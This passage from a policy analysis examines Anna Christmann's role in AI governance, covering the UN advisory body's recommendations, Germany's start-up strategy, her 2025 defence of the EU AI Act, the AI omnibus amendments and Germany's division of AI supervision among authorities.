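The advisory body also considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce, like the one for nuclear energy. It decided against recommending one for now, because its consultations had not established a case for such powers and governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It named developments that could change this assessment, including the prospect of uncontrollable systems and signs of "superintelligence", and admitted that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear. It wanted the scientific panel to watch for such developments, which only works if the panel recognises the signs early and governments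 can then act faster than they usually do when founding an international agency.

### What can be attributed to Christmann

The final report represents a "majority consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". For instance, it attributes a worry about highly personalised AI only to "some Advisory Body members", whom it does not name. Members also had different roles. GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* discloses that the outlet's founder, the political scientist Ian Bremmer, served as a rapporteur. Christmann's name on the list shows that she took part and broadly accepted the result, but not which proposals she wanted, opposed or tolerated.

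The interim report notes that many jurisdictions regard real-time biometric surveillance by the police as an unacceptable risk. This matches what Christmann had told the Bundestag a few weeks before, but it does not show that she influenced the passage. On companies that develop and use AI, the report says that governance "cannot rely on self-regulation alone" and calls for binding norms. That fits poorly with the codes of conduct that Germany, France and Italy had just proposed for foundation models. Christmann was speaking for the German government while she sat on the advisory body, and neither the report nor the proposal settles what she herself thought.

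Apart from her remarks to Bacherle about the UN's wide membership, the sources consulted contain no comment by Christmann on the advisory body, and none on its two reports. They also contain no statement by her on catastrophic risk from AI or on loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. She may have spoken about either elsewhere. The closest she came in these sources was her 2018 assurance that AI is no superpower and her 2023 answer on frontier AI, but she did not say in either whether she considers such a catastrophe possible.

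### What became of the recommendations

Governments took up the first two recommendations. They adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, in the same month the final report appeared, but had been negotiating it well before then. The advisory body therefore probably influenced the Compact mainly through its interim report and consultations, if at all. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through the resolution *Aufgabenstellung und Modalitäten für die Einrichtung und die Arbeitsweise* (2025), which refers back to the Compact.

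The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 (Desmarais, 2026, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*). They serve for three years, again in a personal capacity, and the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to its *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so he has now led both scientific assessments Bacherle asked about, the one from the summit and the one that grew out of the UN body's work.

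The panel presented a preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Guterres told the meeting that companies were deploying the technology "faster than anyone – including the people building it – can keep up", according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. He named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as the next priorities.

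The advisory body had recommended that the Dialogue meet twice a year, but the second session is due in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first. According to the UN (2026), Guterres's executive office, the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies share the secretariat, in place of a single AI office. In 2023, Christmann had described a permanent worldwide process as an open question. That process now exists for evidence and discussion, but it cannot inspect models or fine developers, powers that in Germany come from the AI Act.

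## AI start-ups and the 2025 case against reopening the AI Act

Christmann's main job at the ministry was to help young companies, including those that build or use AI. The governing parties had promised a national start-up strategy in their 2021 coalition agreement, and the Economy Ministry led the work on it. *Fit für Start-ups* (Lexa, 2022) reported that she met the advisory board for the young digital economy on 9 March 2022. The cabinet adopted the strategy on 27 July, according to the digital industry association Bitkom (2022).

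### The start-up strategy

The strategy combined about 130 measures from several ministries. Christmann could shape the consultation and the overall plan, but other departments controlled much of the money and all of the tax law.

The consultation went well. The start-up association Startup-Verband (2023) noted that the government had begun work within its first hundred days and had actively involved the start-up scene. When the draft appeared, a columnist for the German technology site Basic Thinking (2022) also praised the dialogue and said the draft dealt with long-known problems. But he doubted that the measures would make Germany "fit for start-ups", as Christmann intended.

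A year later, Seth reported in Entrepreneur that Germany had implemented 45 percent of its "€30 billion startup strategy", and quoted Christmann's view that start-ups are central to revitalising the economy. The €30 billion is the public and private venture capital that the government hoped to mobilise by 2030, building on a €10 billion fund the previous government had set up. The 45 percent is a share of the strategy's measures, not the money, and counts small and large programmes equally.

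Two of the more important financial steps were successes for the coalition but only partly for Christmann, because they came from elsewhere in the government. The Finance and Justice Ministries, both then under FDP ministers, drafted the 2023 law that improved the tax treatment of employee shares. The Finance Ministry also promoted the WIN initiative of 2024, in which companies and the state development bank KfW agreed to improve conditions for venture capital. The next government kept WIN and planned to double the private money in it, according to a Bundestag paper.

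In a Bitkom survey taken around the middle of the parliamentary term, 203 technology start-ups gave federal start-up policy an average school grade of 3.7, where 1 is the best and 6 the worst. Only 7 percent called it good or very good. Venture capital had become scarcer everywhere as interest rates rose, which may have lowered the ratings, but Bitkom also found that the government was slow to carry out its promises. Bitkom's *Startup-Politik* (2024) counted 58 measures for start-ups in the coalition agreement and the digital strategy, of which the government had completed 22, started 32 and not begun 4.

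Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), a private foundation, later reviewed the strategy and called its record mixed. It said the main contribution was treating start-up policy for the first time as a joint task for several ministries. This is also the part Christmann can claim the most credit for, since her ministry ran it.

Better access to public contracts was among the plans the coalition left unfinished. A state that buys from a young AI company gives it revenue and a reference for other customers, without taking a share in it. In September 2024, the government's second progress report, published as a Bundestag paper, still described this access as in preparation. The coalition collapsed that November, before parliament had passed a law on it. In July 2025, start-up-friendly purchasing was again among Bitkom's (2025) demands for AI start-ups, along with computing power, open data and more capital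 from institutional investors.

### Computing power and European models

A company that trains its own language model has to pay for computing power long before it has customers. A study by the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and its partners (2023) set out a plan called Large European AI Models (LEAM). A specialist team would run computers built for large models, train such models and make them available to others, in cooperation with existing projects such as OpenGPT-X and Aleph Alpha.

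Germany didn't build a centre of this kind while Christmann was in office. The largest public investment was Jupiter, a supercomputer in Jülich. The EU, the Research Ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid for it, so it was not her project either. Jupiter is one of the machines available to OpenEuroLLM, a European project for open language models. The government told the Bundestag that the project had guaranteed access to more than ten million hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs). It said it could not compare this with commercial developers because most of them publish no figures.

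Developers of openly available models do publish some figures on training compute. Meta reported about 31 million GPU hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported fewer than 3 million for its V3 model. The chips differ, so the comparison is rough, but ten million hours was enough to train a respectable model at the time, though not to keep pace with the leading American companies, which were increasing their computing power every year.

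Start-ups also faced obstacles besides a shortage of computing power. When Aleph Alpha stopped trying to build the best large model, its founder Jonas Andrulis told Fortune (2024) that having a European language model was "not sufficient as a business model". If he was right, slow progress on public purchasing may have hurt companies like his as much as the shortage of computing power did.

### Sandboxes and national rules

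The start-up strategy also promised regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can test a product under supervision and learn about legal problems before it has spent its money on the finished version. The 2024 progress report promised start-ups more room for such tests. A year earlier, Barbara Benkstein of the AfD had asked in the digital committee how many AI sandboxes the government was funding and for how long. According to the Bundestag's minutes, Christmann answered that she didn't know by heart and that the ministry would have to count. She would probably have remembered a flagship project.

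In July 2023 Christmann told Table.Media, "We are not planning any national AI regulation in Germany" (*AI regulation*, 2023). She was stating government policy, which also suited start-ups. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so a company in Berlin can sell in Lisbon under the same rules. National additions would have removed part of that advantage.

Germany has largely kept to this. Its *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) implements the AI Act by naming the authorities, setting some smaller fines and organising the sandboxes. It requires the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, to run at least one AI sandbox. Universities, research institutes and their spin-offs get priority access, as small companies and start-ups already do under the AI Act.

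Companies can also test high-risk systems under real conditions outside a sandbox if the authority approves their plan. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, a rule that KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026) highlighted for the association's member companies. The AI Act lets each country decide whether silence counts as approval, and Germany decided that it does. This helps start-ups that can't wait long, but a risky test could go ahead because an overworked office hadn't reviewed it.

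### The keynote of April 2025

Christmann made her fullest public case for the AI Act on 9 April 2025 at DMEA, a digital health trade fair in Berlin. The DMEA (2025) programme lists her for 20 minutes from 13:10. She had left the Bundestag in March but was still a commissioner in the caretaker government. The CDU/CSU and SPD presented their coalition agreement for the next government the same day.

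According to the DMEA organisers' summary, *Why Europe should stick to its AI Act*, Christmann said that some people were already starting to question the Act again, and that this was "not my personal recommendation". The wording makes this one of the few statements on the Act that she presented as her own opinion. She argued that restarting the debate would create legal uncertainty for everyone for the next few years, and that Europe should instead apply the rules pragmatically so that companies could rely on them.

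A company that develops software to detect tumours, for example, must decide early which data to collect, which tests to run and what to document, because it can't easily recreate these records later. While the rules are being renegotiated, it can either spend money on meeting requirements that may disappear or wait and lose time. If the requirements are dropped, competitors that did nothing may even have an advantage.

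### What the reopening brought

Europe reopened the Act despite the arguments against doing so. Germany's new digital ministry pushed for a one-year delay, lighter duties for smaller companies and the removal of the fundamental rights impact assessment, MLex reported in *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act*. For this assessment, public bodies and some companies must examine whom a high-risk system could harm before they use it. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

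The Commission proposed its changes on 19 November 2025 in the digital omnibus on AI, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The high-risk duties would otherwise have started six days later. Until lawmakers adopted the changes, companies had to prepare for the original deadline even though it would probably be postponed.

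Several governments worried about this. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in February, Ireland asked for fixed, predictable extensions to give everyone legal certainty. The talks stalled in late April after twelve hours of negotiation. In *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), the Green group in the European Parliament (Greens/EFA) blamed the conservative EPP group and Chancellor Friedrich Merz, and warned of a "total legal vacuum". By then the deadline was so close that failing to change the Act would have caused more confusion than changing it, which reversed the earlier argument against reopening it. Even the Greens said they had come to close a deal. Parliament adopted the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

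The Council's statement on the final vote, published by the EU's diplomatic service as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the main changes:

- Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- Duties for high-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.
- AI in machinery leaves the Act's direct scope, and the Commission can set requirements for it under the machinery rules.
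- Member states have until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes.
- A new ban covers AI that creates sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse.

Christmann was right that reopening the Act would unsettle companies, but the debate over the text itself took eight months, not several years. The ministry got a longer delay than it had asked for but failed to remove the impact assessment, and German law now fines companies up to €50,000 for not carrying one out.

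The prediction may still come true for her audience at the trade fair. The Commission can now use further legal acts to limit the AI Act's application where the rules for medical devices already contain similar requirements. Until it does, manufacturers can't be sure which rules will apply in 2028.

Leaving the Act alone would not have guaranteed certainty either. The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards for the high-risk duties, and Germany had not yet named its authorities, so even a company that knew the law well might still not have known what an inspector would accept. The new sandbox deadline causes a smaller problem of the same kind, because a country that uses all the time allowed will open its sandbox only four months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin.

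Her argument is also of little use to a company that understands the rules but finds them too expensive. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus several thousand euros for checking it. Industry considered such estimates too low. Two weeks before the keynote, the industry federation BDI (2025) listed the AI Act among a series of recent EU rules for the health sector, along with those on medical devices, diagnostics and data. A company that has to comply with all of them may care more about their total cost than about whether any one of them stays the same. Simpler rules for overlapping cases might reduce that cost, but a delay doesn't.

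### Trustworthy AI as a mark of quality

Second, Christmann argued that reliable rules would let Europe set a standard, with trustworthy AI as a "special mark of quality". She saw a particular opportunity for Germany in health care.

One difficulty with this as an industrial strategy is that an American supplier that complies with the Act can display the same CE mark as a German one. European companies would gain an advantage mainly if they met the requirements earlier or more cheaply, or if customers outside Europe valued the mark. The mark's value also depends on the checks behind it, and in 2023 Christmann had presented the government's opposition to mandatory outside testing for high-risk systems in general. Her idea is strongest in health care, because independent bodies already examine many medical devices and hospitals have good reason to pay for safety. Because the omnibus postponed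 the duties, nobody knows yet whether buyers will value the mark.

### Health data for private research

Christmann spent the rest of the keynote on data. She praised the electronic patient record, which Germany now creates for everyone with statutory health insurance who doesn't object. She said only three to four percent had opted out, and that people see the point of providing data when a service is useful to them. She wanted the same pragmatism in a planned law on research data. She thought it unwise to treat publicly funded researchers as the "good guys" and privately funded ones with suspicion, and said the health industry needed access too.

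The low number of objections is weaker evidence than she suggested. Many people keep the default, and some may not have known they had a choice. Accepting a record that their own doctor can read also does not necessarily mean they agree to let a pharmaceutical company analyse it.

Her point about funding is more convincing. Companies develop most new medicines, and universities can also handle data carelessly. It makes more sense to ask what the researchers want to find out, how well they protect the data and whether they publish the results than who funds them. But the summary of her speech mentions no such conditions, which patients would need to know. Industry agreed with her on access. A few months later, BDI (2025) argued that the sector, with a million employees and €103 billion in value added, depends on the intelligent use of medical data. A year after her speech, the Health Ministry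 was still pressing for faster access, according to heise online's *DMEA 2026* (2026).

### Who supervises AI in Germany

Pragmatic implementation also requires an authority that responds to enquiries. In November 2023, Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU asked Christmann who would do this in Germany. Christmann replied that the government favoured the authorities already responsible for each sector and would see later whether it needed new ones. To avoid bottlenecks, it also wanted to separate market surveillance, which means checking AI systems on the market, from notification, which means approving the testing bodies that examine some systems before sale.

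The EU's deadline for naming the authorities was 2 August 2025. Monsees and Fuß explain in *The AI Act in Germany* that Christmann's government produced a draft law only in December 2024, after the coalition had broken up, and that the draft lapsed with the old Bundestag. The next government started again, and the Bundestag passed its law on 11 June 2026, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetzesbeschluss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2026). Pappelbaum (2026) reported in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* that the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, let the law pass in July after a call for mediation had failed.

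The law makes the Federal Network Agency the central authority, which sounds like the opposite of what Christmann had described. But the agency is responsible only where the law names nobody else:

| AI system | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| In medical devices, toys and similar products | The existing product safety authorities |
| In regulated financial services | Mainly BaFin, the financial regulator |
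| High-risk systems for police, borders, justice and elections | An independent chamber at the Network Agency |
| Used by public bodies of the 16 states | State authorities |
| Most others, such as hiring software | The Network Agency |

Christmann's sector principle therefore survived. Hiring software had no product safety authority to inherit it, so the government assigned it to an existing agency. The law covers notification in a separate section and assigns it mostly to the bodies that already do it for each kind of product. In March 2026 the digital ministry defended the bill in terms close to hers, saying that it was deliberately creating no new "AI super-authority" and that companies would keep their familiar contacts (Bundesregierung, 2026).

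The drawback is a complicated system. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the AfD counted six federal and 16 state authorities, 43 new posts at the Network Agency and €49 million in extra costs a year. Bitkom (2026) welcomed the law for settling who does what, but feared 16 different interpretations of the same Act. A start-up that sells learning software to public schools could run into this, because each state oversees how its own schools use AI. A new centre at the Network Agency is supposed to coordinate the authorities, but its recommendations are not binding. Spreading the work over many offices may prevent the bottlenecks Christmann worried about, but it makes contradictory answers more likely. The government must review the arrangement within 18 months.

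### The Greens after she left parliament

In October 2025, a month before the omnibus proposal, the Greens put a motion to the Bundestag titled *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2025). It described the AI Act as a great opportunity for Germany and called for legal certainty, sandboxes, and the Act to take effect in full on the original timetable. Christmann had taken the same position at the trade fair. Franziska Brantner, who as state secretary two years earlier had defended voluntary codes for foundation models, also signed the motion.

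On other points the party had moved away from what Christmann had presented for the government. It wanted a one-stop shop for companies and asked whether one coordinating body could oversee all the EU's digital laws, a more centralised approach than her sector model. It also wanted German law to rule out AI-based biometric identification in public spaces, both live and from recordings, though it left room for narrow exceptions in searches for individual suspects in the most serious crimes. In 2023 she had called for a ban only on live identification.

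On 10 June 2026, the CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted in the digital committee to recommend rejecting the motion, while the Left abstained. According to the committee's report, the CDU/CSU thanked the government for its work on the omnibus, and the SPD thought events in Brussels had overtaken the motion. The Greens seem to have accepted part of this. On the same day, they voted against the implementing law because they found the supervision too weak and not independent enough, and they proposed a resolution with 21 demands. Most came from the October motion, but the resolution dropped the original timetable and asked only that the EU leave the Act's rules for AI in security agencies untouched.
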